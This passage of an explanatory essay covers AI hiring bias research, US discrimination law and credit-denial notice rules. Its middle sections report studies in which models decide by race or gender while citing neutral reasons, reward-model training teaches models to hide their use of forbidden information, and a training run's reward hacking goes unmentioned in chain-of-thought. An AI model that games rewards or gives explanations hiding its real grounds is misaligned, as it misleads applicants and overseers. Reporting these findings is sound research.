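Wang and colleagues traced much of this to *post-training*, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and human norms. They compared ten models before and after post-training and found that the advantage for women rose from under 3% to over 13%, the advantage for Black candidates from about 2% to about 10%, and the penalty for disabled candidates from about 3% to about 8%. Qualifications also affected the models' decisions far more after post-training, so some of the increase may come from the models becoming more sensitive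 to everything in the file. But the effects of race and gender grew proportionally more than the effect of any qualification.

Training data may be one reason the models treated disability differently. The researchers could check this only for Olmo 3, because its developers publish their training data. Its safety examples advocating a group's equality covered disability 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. This fits the results, but a comparison within one model family can't show that having fewer examples caused the penalty.

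Other experiments found bias in the opposite direction. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés written for jobs in Singapore, and the models favoured résumés with signs that the applicant was a Chinese or white man. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) had six small models rate how well a job suited a candidate. Words like "competitive" and "dominant" in the advertisement lowered women's ratings, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered those of non-white candidates. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (every candidate in one group outscored every candidate in the other), the gender gap was 0.31 and the racial gaps ranged from 0.65 to 0.76.

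Like Karvonen and Marks, Kitahara and Yamaguchi changed what the model read about the job, but they got the opposite result. Their models were much smaller and their advertisements deliberately used loaded language, so both findings can be right. An employer can't safely assume that a model will favour any particular group. With a different model or job advertisement, Tamika Williams, instead of Todd Baker, might have received the neutral rejection.

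### Whether asking for reasons makes a model fairer

Tan and colleagues tested whether having to explain itself makes a model more careful, as an employer might hope. They started with 100 neutral résumés and made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteer work and hobbies associated with particular ethnic groups and genders, while keeping the qualifications the same. Models could infer an applicant's ethnicity almost perfectly, mostly from the languages, and could usually infer gender from the hobbies and activities.

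In one part of the experiment, each model compared a résumé with its neutral original. In another, it scored every résumé separately from 1 to 100. The researchers ran both parts with and without requiring the model to write a two- or three-sentence explanation first. Requiring an explanation did not consistently make the models fairer, and it may have widened the gaps for some models and in some settings.

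This is less encouraging than the first result from Karvonen and Marks, where a sentence or two of reasoning removed the racial gap for three models. But even that gap returned when the employer became more selective, which is when a rejection is most likely. The two studies used different models and groups, so they do not show exactly when reasoning helps. A vendor that requires a hiring tool to explain its decisions would still have to test whether the decisions had improved.

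### How training can teach silence

During post-training, developers often use a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. Ferreira and colleagues point out that the reward model receives only the text of an answer, so it can't check whether the explanation matches what produced the decision. If the instructions forbid using some piece of information, an answer that relies on it gets a lower score when the explanation discloses this, but can get the full score when it doesn't.

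The researchers demonstrated this with two Llama models and sentences such as one about a client who hears good reviews of a toolmaker's service. They asked the model to choose "his" or "her" for the toolmaker without relying on gender stereotypes about jobs. To measure how much the job mattered, they replaced the job title with a neutral word such as "person" and checked whether the answers became less stereotypical.

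When the researchers generated 16 answers from the larger Llama model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the share of stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%. The share of explanations that acknowledged the stereotype rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. The researchers also trained the model on the reward model's preferences, using both these sentences and maths problems whose prompts contained solutions the model was not supposed to use. In seven of eight comparisons, the forbidden information came to influence the answers more, while acknowledgments grew more slowly or became rarer. Telling the reward model whether the answer had depended on the forbidden information reduced the number of misleading explanations.

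An anti-bias instruction in a hiring tool creates a similar conflict. A model openly breaks the instruction if its reasoning counts an applicant's race, but it can appear to comply by citing résumé format instead. This could help explain why Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' reasoning, although they did not examine how the commercial models had learned to write it.

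Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any product, for *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. A penalty for such shortcuts also directly affected what the model wrote in its chain of thought. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of it in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run.

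Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model's reasoning mentioned its shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the mentions to stop. The shortcuts weren't decisions about people, but a developer who penalised every mention of ethnicity in a hiring model's reasoning would be taking a similar risk. The mentions might stop while the applicants' ethnicity affected the decisions as much as before.

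Not all training has this effect. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, with a related model without it. On loan applications, the two had the same number of unverbalized biases, and for each model the search dropped about 97% of proposed factors because the model openly cited them. The extra training changed which biases appeared, but not how openly they were cited.

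### How far results from test files carry over

Nobody in these experiments was applying for a real job or loan, and many of the files were artificial. Karvonen and Marks found the smallest gaps in their simplest tests, and the gaps grew when they added details from real employers, so their less realistic tests understated discrimination rather than exaggerating it. They also used real résumés of varying quality, so the gaps were not limited to carefully chosen ties.

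The objection is stronger against some of the other experiments. Tan and colleagues made the qualifications identical, so a model had little except languages and hobbies to base its choice on. In a real pool of applicants, differences in experience would settle many cases before such details mattered. Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's race outright, which few résumés do. The automated edits in the search for unverbalized bias produced some odd files, including one for a "Miguel Garcia" with a Hindu affiliation, which a model might treat unusually.

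More realistic experiments would not necessarily find smaller gaps, either. Karvonen and Marks left out the detailed job descriptions that most employers use, and they found that bias appeared and disappeared unpredictably as they changed the prompt. Newer models have replaced many of those tested and may behave better or worse. The results are good evidence that a model can decide by group and give neutral reasons, but they do not show how large the effect would be for a particular employer. Even a gap of 3 percentage points would matter to a large employer, because among 10,000 men and 10,000 equally qualified women it would give one group 300 more interviews.

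### People who follow the recommendation

Many employers have a person review a model's recommendations, which would limit the damage if reviewers corrected for bias. *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, tested whether they do. Its 528 participants completed 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. The study compared white male candidates with Black, Asian or Hispanic male candidates who had similarly strong work histories.

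The researchers simulated the AI system that made the recommendations so that they could control its bias. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate when they saw no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were biased, participants shifted towards the favoured group, whether or not this matched common racial stereotypes, and chose its candidates up to 90% of the time.

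Sources differ on how biased the system had to be to produce that figure. Kitahara and Yamaguchi attribute it to moderate bias, where the system favoured one group in most but not all of its recommendations. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* attributes it to severe bias, where the system always favoured the same group. Severe bias fits the experiment better, because participants closely followed the system's recommendations and the moderately biased version usually favoured its preferred group less than 90% of the time. Moderate bias still changed people's choices, and Wilson and colleagues had based its strength on their measurements of real models.

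Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and social status before they began. This raised their selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotypes by 13%. Under some conditions, biased recommendations influenced even people who thought them poor or unimportant.

A real manager with more time and a stake in the result might disagree with the system more often than the participants did. The candidates were about equally good, so following the system may have seemed a harmless way to break a tie, and no participant had to work with the person they chose.

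The experiment also varied only the recommendations and did not test whether written reasons made people more or less likely to follow them. A reviewer who reads a comment that Todd Baker's résumé has an outdated format can open the résumé, agree, and approve the rejection. The reviewer would have to know what the model had written about the same résumé under a different name to discover the problem.

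## How US courts test an employer's stated reason

An applicant like Todd Baker can rarely see the files of the people an employer preferred, and nobody can observe a manager's motives. US courts therefore often have to infer them from indirect evidence. They usually organise that evidence in three steps, which the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973).

### The three steps

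Green, a Black mechanic, lost his job at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in a general layoff. He blamed racism and joined a protest in which drivers blocked the roads to the plant during the morning rush. When the company later advertised for mechanics, Green applied, and it turned him down because of his protests.

The claimant must first establish a *prima facie case*, which means showing enough to call for an explanation from the employer. Green showed that he belonged to a racial minority, that he was qualified for a job the company was trying to fill, that it rejected him, and that it then kept looking for people with his qualifications. This showing rules out the most common innocent explanations, such as the lack of a vacancy. Courts adapt the list to other kinds of case.

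At the second step, the employer must offer a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason. An illegal blockade of the company's own plant was reason enough.

At the third step, the claimant can try to show that the reason is a pretext. Green had pleaded guilty to obstructing traffic, so he could not easily deny what he had done, but he could look for white employees who had kept their jobs after doing something equally serious to the company. The Court allowed the company to reject people for unlawful disruption "only if this criterion is applied alike to members of all races", so even a true reason does not protect an employer who applies it selectively.

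Judges mostly use these steps when an employer asks for *summary judgment*, a ruling that ends a case before trial because no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Jurors decide only whether the employer discriminated, without working through the steps.

### How little the second step requires

Burdine worked for a Texas state agency that dismissed her in a reorganisation and kept a man in her division. The agency's director testified that she and two others he had dismissed did not work well together. An appeals court required the agency to prove that it had objective grounds for preferring the man. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981). At the second step, an employer must produce evidence of a lawful reason but does not have to persuade the court that the reason is genuine. An employer who stays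 silent loses if the court believes the claimant's first-step evidence. In the European Union, an employer at this stage must prove that it did not discriminate.

The appeals court had feared that employers would "compose fictitious, but legitimate, reasons", but the U.S. Supreme Court thought claimants had enough protection against this. The employer's explanation has to be clear and reasonably specific, so that the claimant can challenge it. The employer will normally try to support it with facts, because it still wants to win. Claimants can also demand evidence from the employer and see the file of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that investigates job discrimination.

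Requiring an employer to give a specific reason backed by facts protects claimants less when a chatbot can find a real weakness in almost any file. The claimant's right to demand evidence may become more useful, because a manager who uses a chatbot can leave prompts and drafts behind.

To meet its burden, an employer also needs admissible evidence of its reason, not just its lawyer's arguments. Someone usually has to testify about the reason, and a chatbot cannot testify.

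### When nobody believes the reason

Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a Missouri halfway house, had a satisfactory record until new managers took over in 1984. Within months they had suspended, demoted and fired him, citing his subordinates' rule violations and a threat he had made to his supervisor. The trial judge found that these were not the real reasons. Managers had ignored worse violations by Hicks's colleagues, and the supervisor had provoked a quarrel to get him to make a threat. But the judge ruled for the employer because Hicks, though he had proved a "crusade" against him, had not proved that it was racial rather than personal.

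In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that a court that disbelieves an employer's reason may find discrimination but does not have to. The dissenters objected that this would help employers who lied in court, and that claimants would have to disprove every other reason a judge might find in the evidence. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that Title VII forbids discrimination, not perjury. He added that a company often relies on a junior employee's account of their own state of mind, so it may give a false reason without lying.

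In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court then settled when a jury's disbelief of the employer's reason can be enough to find discrimination. Roger Reeves was 57 and had worked for a maker of toilet seats for 40 years when it fired him, supposedly for keeping poor attendance records. He testified that the time clock often failed to scan employees' cards, and that he had been in the hospital on the two days a manager cited when dismissing him. The company replaced him with three people in their thirties, one after another. A jury found for Reeves, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because it saw too little additional evidence that age was the motive.

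The Supreme Court unanimously sided with Reeves. It held that a prima facie case, together with good evidence that the employer's reason is false, can be enough to prove discrimination. An employer who lies about its reason may be hiding an unlawful one, and is best placed to reveal the real reason if it is innocent. Disbelief of the stated reason is not enough if the evidence conclusively shows another lawful reason, or if the claimant has only weak evidence of falsity and there is abundant independent evidence that no discrimination occurred.

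A rough calculation shows why *Hicks* and *Reeves* are compatible. A claimant has to show that discrimination is more likely than not. Suppose a juror starts out thinking there is a 60% chance that the employer acted for the stated reason, a 25% chance that it discriminated and a 15% chance that it had some other hidden reason, such as a grudge. If the stated reason turns out to be false, the chance of discrimination rises to 25/40, or about 63%, and the claimant wins. If the juror had started with 15% for discrimination and 25% for other hidden reasons, the chance of discrimination would rise only to 15/40, or about 38%, and the claimant would lose. Jurors don't do this arithmetic, and employers can have several motives at once, but the example shows why the rest of the evidence still matters after the stated reason is proved false.

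### How claimants show pretext

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, considered most of the usual kinds of evidence in *Ismael v. Roundtree* (2025). Ahmed Ismael, an Iraqi-born deputy sheriff, complained that a lieutenant regularly called him a terrorist. The sheriff's office fired him eight days later, saying that he had driven his patrol car to another sheriff's office to ask about jobs and attend an interview. Ismael sued for retaliation, meaning punishment for complaining about discrimination. Courts use a version of the same three steps for such claims.

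Both the timing and an email were suspicious. Three days after the complaint, the sergeant investigating it wrote to the other sheriff's office that Ismael's disciplinary record was fine "thus far". Ismael also had evidence that his employer departed from its own procedures, because officers prepared his termination report before interviewing him about the alleged misconduct. The employer's explanation changed too. The sheriff and the sergeant first insisted that Ismael had been on duty when he made the trip, but the sergeant later said he was probably off duty.

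Former officers served as *comparators*, people in a similar position whose treatment a court can compare with the claimant's. They said they had often run personal errands in patrol cars and that supervisors knew but never punished them. The trial judge thought their conduct was too different from Ismael's to count. The Eleventh Circuit said that imperfect comparisons can still be useful and that a jury should decide how much weight to give them.

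Each kind of evidence can have an innocent explanation. Ismael really had visited the other sheriff's office, and a witness who changes their account may be correcting an honest mistake. The evidence is more persuasive in combination because several innocent explanations would all have to be true.

Lower courts also protect employers who make honest mistakes, under the *honest-belief rule*. Similarly, under *Burdine*, an employer who misjudges applicants' qualifications is not liable for that alone, although the misjudgment may be evidence of pretext. Some appeals courts apply the honest-belief rule only if the employer reasonably relied on particular facts it had at the time.

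### When a decision has more than one motive

An employer may have both lawful and unlawful motives for a decision. Under Title VII, a claimant can win by showing that a protected characteristic was a *motivating factor*, even if other factors also mattered. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway avoids damages and reinstatement. The Second Circuit has held that claimants who argue mixed motives don't have to show pretext to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test* (2025).

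Federal age discrimination law and Section 1981, the race discrimination statute that Ismael used, are stricter. Both require the claimant to prove *but-for causation*, meaning that the decision would have been different without the unlawful motive. That motive does not have to be the only cause. A company might have hired an applicant if she had been younger, or if she had known its software. Her age and her not knowing the software would then both be but-for causes, and the company could lose even though its stated reason was true and affected the decision.

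### A rejection memo written by a chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman applies to manage a company's warehouse planning. The employer's records show the following:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 3 | The hiring manager interviews her and notes: "Knows our software. Good with suppliers. How long would she stay?" |
| March 5 | The manager tells a recruiter to offer the job to a 34-year-old man. |
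| March 12 | Human resources asks for a written reason. The manager gives a chatbot the woman's résumé and the job advertisement, and signs the memo it drafts. |

The memo's two reasons are her limited experience with planning software and a lack of examples of leading remote teams. She sues under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which protects people aged 40 and over.

She satisfies the first step because she is over 40 and qualified, the company rejected her, and it hired someone much younger. At the second step, the memo gives the company a clear and specific explanation, which the manager can repeat in testimony. This is more than the director in *Burdine* offered when he spoke of friction among staff.

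The memo also helps the company avoid some common mistakes. It contains no careless remark about wanting someone "energetic", and the company can use the same wording when it replies to the EEOC, files court papers and prepares the manager to testify. That would make it harder for a claimant to point to shifting explanations.

The applicant's lawyer can ask the manager under oath how much software experience the job required and when remote teams became a concern. A manager who had thought about these things before deciding should be able to answer, but one who signed whatever the chatbot wrote may be no better able to answer than the assistant at Autofit, who said she had pasted in ChatGPT's text without reading it properly.

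The interview notes weaken the manager's stated reason more, because they record that the applicant knew the software. The manager could say that "knows" meant only basic familiarity, but would have to explain why nobody wrote that down at the time. The new employee's file may also show no experience leading remote teams, which would make him a useful comparator.

The memo's date also matters. Employers often write up their reasons after deciding, and a late memo can accurately report what a manager thought earlier. But nothing written before March 12 mentions either reason. If the manager first thought of them when reading the chatbot's draft, they cannot have caused the March 5 decision. Sincerely believing them by March 12 would not help the employer, because the honest-belief rule concerns what the manager believed when making the decision.

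A judge would probably let this case go to trial. Under *Reeves*, jurors who disbelieved the memo could infer that the company had rejected the applicant because of her age. The question about how long she would stay would support that inference, though whoever asked it might have thought she was overqualified and likely to leave. If messages showed that the manager had simply wanted to hire a friend, the memo would still be dishonest, but as in *Hicks*, the real reason might not be discrimination.

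The company would have a much better defence if the chatbot had written its assessment on March 4 and the manager had relied on it. Even if the assessment had falsely claimed that she did not know the software, the manager might sincerely have believed it. Courts that require reasonable reliance on particular facts could still ask why the manager trusted the chatbot over the interview notes.

Creel and Rynarzewska warn in *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers* that jurors may not accept such a defence. They cite Pew Research Center data in which more than eight in ten American adults were concerned about bias in AI hiring decisions. They argue that jurors who think these tools are biased will doubt an employer who says it had no reason to suspect a problem, and could then infer intent under *Reeves*. Their warning is plausible, but general distrust of AI is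 not evidence of what this manager believed, since a juror could think the chatbot was biased and still accept that the manager trusted it.

### A biased person behind an unbiased signature

The person who signs a rejection may have no unlawful motive but rely on someone who does. Lawyers call this the *cat's paw* theory, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a hospital employee said that supervisors hostile to his military service had invented special work rules for him and then reported him for breaking them. Another manager investigated before firing him. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap* explains that the hospital argued her investigation removed the effect of the supervisors' bias, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

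According to Sigda's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*, an employer is liable under *Staub* if a supervisor, acting out of bias, does something intended to bring about a dismissal or similar action, and that act is a *proximate cause* of the action. A proximate cause is one connected directly enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible. Whistleblowers Blog's *Staub wins at Supreme Court* quotes Scalia as writing that the final decision-maker's own judgment does not automatically break this connection.

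Suppose a supervisor who thinks the 58-year-old is too old writes unfairly negative notes about her, and an unbiased manager has a chatbot summarise them. The summary may remove an obvious sneer about her age but keep the supervisor's low rating. If the manager relies on the summary, *Staub* suggests that the chatbot's neutral wording and the manager's good faith would not necessarily protect the company. However, the military service law in *Staub* required only that bias be a motivating factor, while an age claimant would have to show that the decision would have been different without the supervisor's bias.

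*Staub* is hard to apply when the bias begins in the model, because it requires a supervisor who acts from hostility and intends to cause harm. If the model itself marked down an applicant for her age, it would still be unclear whose motive counts.

### What has changed since 2025

In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court ended some lower courts' requirement that majority-group claimants show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. A white or male claimant must now meet the same requirements at the first step as anyone else.

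Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, criticized the three-step test itself in *Ames*. Thomas wrote that requiring proof of pretext "demands more than the text of Title VII", Bloomberg Government reports. The two had already objected to the test in March 2025, when the Court declined to hear *Hittle v. City of Stockton*. Thomas said the Court had made up the test "out of whole cloth", according to Employment Law Worldview.

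Some appeals courts have since loosened the third step. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Chip Away at Decades-Old Workplace Bias Test in Courts* (2025) describes two cases. The Fourth Circuit let a professor go to trial on her claim that Morgan State University paid her less than male colleagues. The Tenth Circuit did the same for a worker who alleged that L3Harris Technologies fired him after refusing to let him book extra-legroom airline seats for a medical condition. In both cases, concurring judges warned against applying the test mechanically.

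The Eleventh Circuit went further in Ismael's case in December 2025, holding that a judge cannot end a case solely because the claimant has failed to disprove the employer's reason. The judge must consider whether all the evidence together, which the court calls a "convincing mosaic", would allow a jury to find discrimination or retaliation. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide that.

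Lawyers disagree about how to describe the resulting split. LexBlog says that the Fourth, Seventh, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits allow claimants to reach trial without showing pretext, while eight others require them to show it. It counts the Second Circuit among the eight, despite that court's more lenient rule for mixed motives. Employment Law Worldview points out that the Seventh Circuit rejected the "convincing mosaic" test in 2016. The court's current test is no narrower, since it considers whether the evidence as a whole supports an inference of discrimination, as Bloomberg Government explains.

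The Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to resolve the disagreement. In January 2026 it refused to hear an appeal by a former medical school dean, without asking his employer to respond (Sheridan and Myers, 2026, *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas*). In October 2026 it refused to hear the case of a Black career counsellor whom a government contractor had fired (Law360, *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*). These refusals do not mean that the Court approves of the test.

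### Whether to drop the test

Critics say the test distracts judges from whether discrimination occurred. In *Hittle*, Thomas thought the claimant had "ample" evidence of discriminatory intent, yet the lower courts ruled against the claimant for failing to show pretext. Sandra Sperino, a law professor interviewed by Bloomberg Government, also objects to the second step because it gives employers' reasons legal effect without full proof. Without the test, a judge would apply the ordinary summary judgment rule and ask whether a reasonable jury could find discrimination from all the evidence.

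Defenders of the test value its predictability. Michael Steinberg, a law firm partner, told Bloomberg Government that courts like tests with definite elements. Employers also use the test to end weak claims before an expensive trial, and dropping it could unsettle decades of rulings on age, disability, race and sex discrimination. In response to the complaint that judges invented the test, the civil rights lawyer Paul Mollica argues that they had to work out the details because Congress never defined "discriminate" in Title VII and denied the EEOC the power to make substantive rules.

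According to LexBlog, dropping the pretext requirement would probably change few results, because an employee who cannot show pretext in a retaliation case cannot show but-for causation either. The Eleventh Circuit admits that it has never published an opinion finding enough evidence for trial after a claimant failed to show pretext, although it reached that result in an unpublished opinion in 2023.

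LexBlog's argument leaves out decisions with two but-for causes. A company might reject the 58-year-old because she lacks software experience but overlook the same gap in a younger applicant. She can't prove the stated reason false, because it is true and affected the decision, yet the company would not have rejected her if she were younger. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, she could still win by showing that the company applied its standard unequally. The problem is that some judges read the third step more narrowly, as Ismael's trial judge did when he set aside evidence that did not directly disprove the stated reason.

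That narrow reading helps employers most when a chatbot has found a real weakness in the claimant's file, because the reason is then hardest to disprove. The Eleventh Circuit's approach seems better suited to such cases, and it keeps the first-step presumption. If courts abandoned the whole test, claimants would lose that presumption, and an employer could more easily stay silent and wait for the claimant to prove a discriminatory motive.

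### Neutral policies and hidden aims

A decision-maker can also hide an unlawful aim behind a rule that applies to everyone. On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about this from Montgomery County, Maryland, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). A parents' group says that the county designed its admissions policy for four selective middle schools to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian American students. Students who score well enough on standardised tests enter a lottery, but those from more affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher scores to qualify.

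The Fourth Circuit ruled against the parents because Asian American students still made up a larger share of those admitted to the schools than of applicants. The Supreme Court will consider whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a neutral policy intentionally discriminates against it. The parents argue that the Fourth Circuit's comparison would let officials set a racial target, reach it and avoid any inquiry into their motive. The county says its lottery is colourblind and has no unlawful purpose.

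The case concerns public schools and the Constitution, so a ruling would not automatically change the rules for private employers. It could still affect how courts treat a neutral criterion that someone chose because of its effect on a racial group. If the parents win, officials could face a trial over their motives even when the group they allegedly targeted remains overrepresented.

### Why motive now matters more in federal law

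A cover reason is less useful against a disparate impact claim, which does not depend on motive. The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate impact rules since April 2025, when President Trump directed agencies in Executive Order 14281 to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its Title VI regulations to eliminate disparate impact liability under that law, which bars race discrimination in federally funded programmes. The law firm Steptoe describes both moves as part of a coordinated federal effort.

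In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made a similar change for credit by amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the advocacy group the National Consumer Law Center, compares the old and new texts. The old text applied to lenders much the same disparate impact test that Title VII applies to employers. The new text states that the Act does not provide for this "effects test".

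Suppose a lender refuses far more women than men because its model uses a factor that barely improves predictions. Under the old regulation, the lender would have had to justify using that factor, whatever its motive. Under the new one, a woman who relies on the Act has to show that the lender intended to treat women worse. If the lender gives a respectable reason and she can't prove a hidden motive, her claim is likely to fail.

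The new regulation still covers *proxies* (neutral criteria that stand in for a protected characteristic) if a lender designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people. A lender who picks postcodes to exclude an ethnic group would therefore still break the law, but a lender whose model learned the same pattern without anyone intending it might not.

The CFPB says it is following the best reading of the Act. NCLC replies that regulators and courts accepted disparate impact in credit for about 50 years, and that Congress modelled the Act on employment law that already recognised it. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court to strike the new regulation down. Courts can also reject the CFPB's interpretation in individual cases, because they do not have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

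Job applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, since an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Creel and Rynarzewska stress that private lawsuits continue and warn that a future administration could pursue employers for what they do now. The claimant's deadline for filing a charge with the EEOC, generally 180 or 300 days, limits that risk.

Federal housing law also still allows disparate impact claims, including over mortgages, although the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on them. Some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender, partly over AI models that the state said could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. New Jersey adopted new disparate impact rules that December. A lender with customers in several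 states may therefore have to justify a model's effects in one state but only its motives in another.

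## Notices that must state why credit was refused

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles people to know why an American lender refused them credit even if they don't complain, whereas an employer can usually wait for a complaint before giving a reason for a rejection. A lender that gives the wrong reason can break this law even without a discriminatory motive, so an applicant can challenge the notice itself without proving intent.

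### What the notice must contain

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* sets out the detailed rules in Regulation B, with official comments. A lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. It also has 30 days to give notice after it refuses an incomplete application, closes an existing account or worsens its terms. This notice, called an *adverse action notice*, normally has to be in writing. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give it orally.

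The notice can at first leave out the reasons and instead tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them. The lender then has 30 days to answer. Applicants who don't ask may never learn why they were refused. Businesses with revenues above $1 million also have to ask in writing to get written reasons.

When the lender gives reasons, they must be specific and must be the *principal reasons*, the main factors behind the refusal. Citing "internal standards" or saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason. If a bankruptcy triggered an automatic refusal, the notice must mention the bankruptcy. A lender that had enough information to decide can't give an incomplete application as the reason.

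A notice can still be very short. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is acceptable. The lender must name the factor even when its connection to repaying a loan is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car.

Regulation B sets no maximum number of reasons, but according to the official comments, giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. A long list can bury the reason that mattered most. This comment is only advice, however, and lenders are required to disclose every principal reason, so a lender with five should give all five.

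### Why lenders have to explain themselves

Congress added this duty in 1976, partly to discourage discrimination. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal should be less willing to refuse someone because of race or sex. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces this reasoning through the law's legislative history. The notice is also meant to educate applicants, who can use it to correct mistakes in their records or improve their chances next time.

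Both purposes depend on the notice stating the real reason for the refusal. If a lender refuses an applicant because of her ethnicity but writes "insufficient income", the notice serves neither purpose, however clear it is. The requirement also deters lenders less if they expect nobody to check their reasons, and an applicant can rarely see how the lender weighed her income.

### The separate notice about credit reports

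The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires a lender to tell a refused borrower if it relied on information from outside sources, such as a report from a credit bureau. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. The FCRA duty also covers landlords and employers who use such reports.

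The FCRA disclosure covers what lowered an applicant's credit score, while the ECOA notice must give the lender's reasons for refusing credit. Suppose large card balances are the main reason an applicant's score is low, but the lender refuses her because she has just changed jobs. The FCRA disclosure would list the card balances, and the ECOA notice would have to mention the job change. According to the official comments, listing the score factors does not satisfy ECOA.

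Treating the factors behind a credit score as the reasons for a refusal could give a lender a convenient cover reason. The factors are genuine and come from a respected source, but they don't show that the score contributed to the refusal.

### Finding the principal reasons on a scorecard

Many lenders use a *scorecard*, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. One method that Regulation B accepts is to compare a refused applicant's points on each factor with the average for people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average become the principal reasons for the refusal.

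Suppose a scorecard has four factors and a pass mark of 125. *Utilization* is the share of available credit that a person is already using, and *inquiries* are lenders' recent checks of that person's credit file.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Comparison average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Income | 35 | 36 | 1 |
| Inquiries | 10 | 14 | 4 |
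| Total | 80 | 130 | 50 |

Utilization and length of history account for 45 of the applicant's 50 missing points, so the notice should name them. Raising both scores to the average would give her exactly 125 points, and she would pass. Income accounts for one missing point, so raising that score to the average would give her 81, and the lender would still refuse her.

Suppose a chatbot writes a fluent, polite letter explaining that her income does not comfortably support the loan. The letter is unfaithful because it leads with the factor that mattered least, and it breaks the rule if it leaves out the two that mattered most. She would need the scorecard to discover this, since income is the reason most people would expect and the explanation is slightly true, as she did score below average on income.

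Regulation B also lets lenders compare the applicant with all applicants, not just those near the pass mark, which can change the order of the reasons. If the averages for all applicants were 32, 38, 35 and 12, her shortfalls would be 17, 18, 0 and 2, and length of history would come first. The lender therefore has some choice of which reason to emphasise, but neither calculation would justify a letter citing income.

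### When a model does more than add points

A scorecard treats each factor separately. In a more complex model, the effect of one factor may depend on another, and there may be no single correct list of principal reasons.

Shanklin and colleagues examine several tests of whether an explanation is faithful. *Sufficiency* measures whether the named factors would produce the same result on their own. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much the support for that result falls when those factors are removed. Suppose an applicant has a bankruptcy and a large unpaid debt, either of which would be enough for a refusal. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy scores well on sufficiency, because the bankruptcy alone would lead to a refusal, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the debt would still lead to a refusal without it. A third test checks whether the numerical weights in an explanation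 predict how the model's score changes. The researchers show that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

They then apply their analysis to a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing adverse action notices. The method starts with the profile of an approved applicant and switches the factors, one at a time, to the refused applicant's values. A factor's *Shapley value* is its average effect on the predicted risk over every possible order of switching. The factors with the largest values become the reasons given in the notice.

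In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization together add 4 units of risk, but neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 units and inquiries add 2.5. The method switches factors one at a time and assigns all 4 units to whichever of the first two it switches second, so each averages 2 over all the orders. A notice with two reasons would therefore name late payments and inquiries, even though correcting the utilization figure alone would remove 4 units, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure was a mistake in the credit report, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

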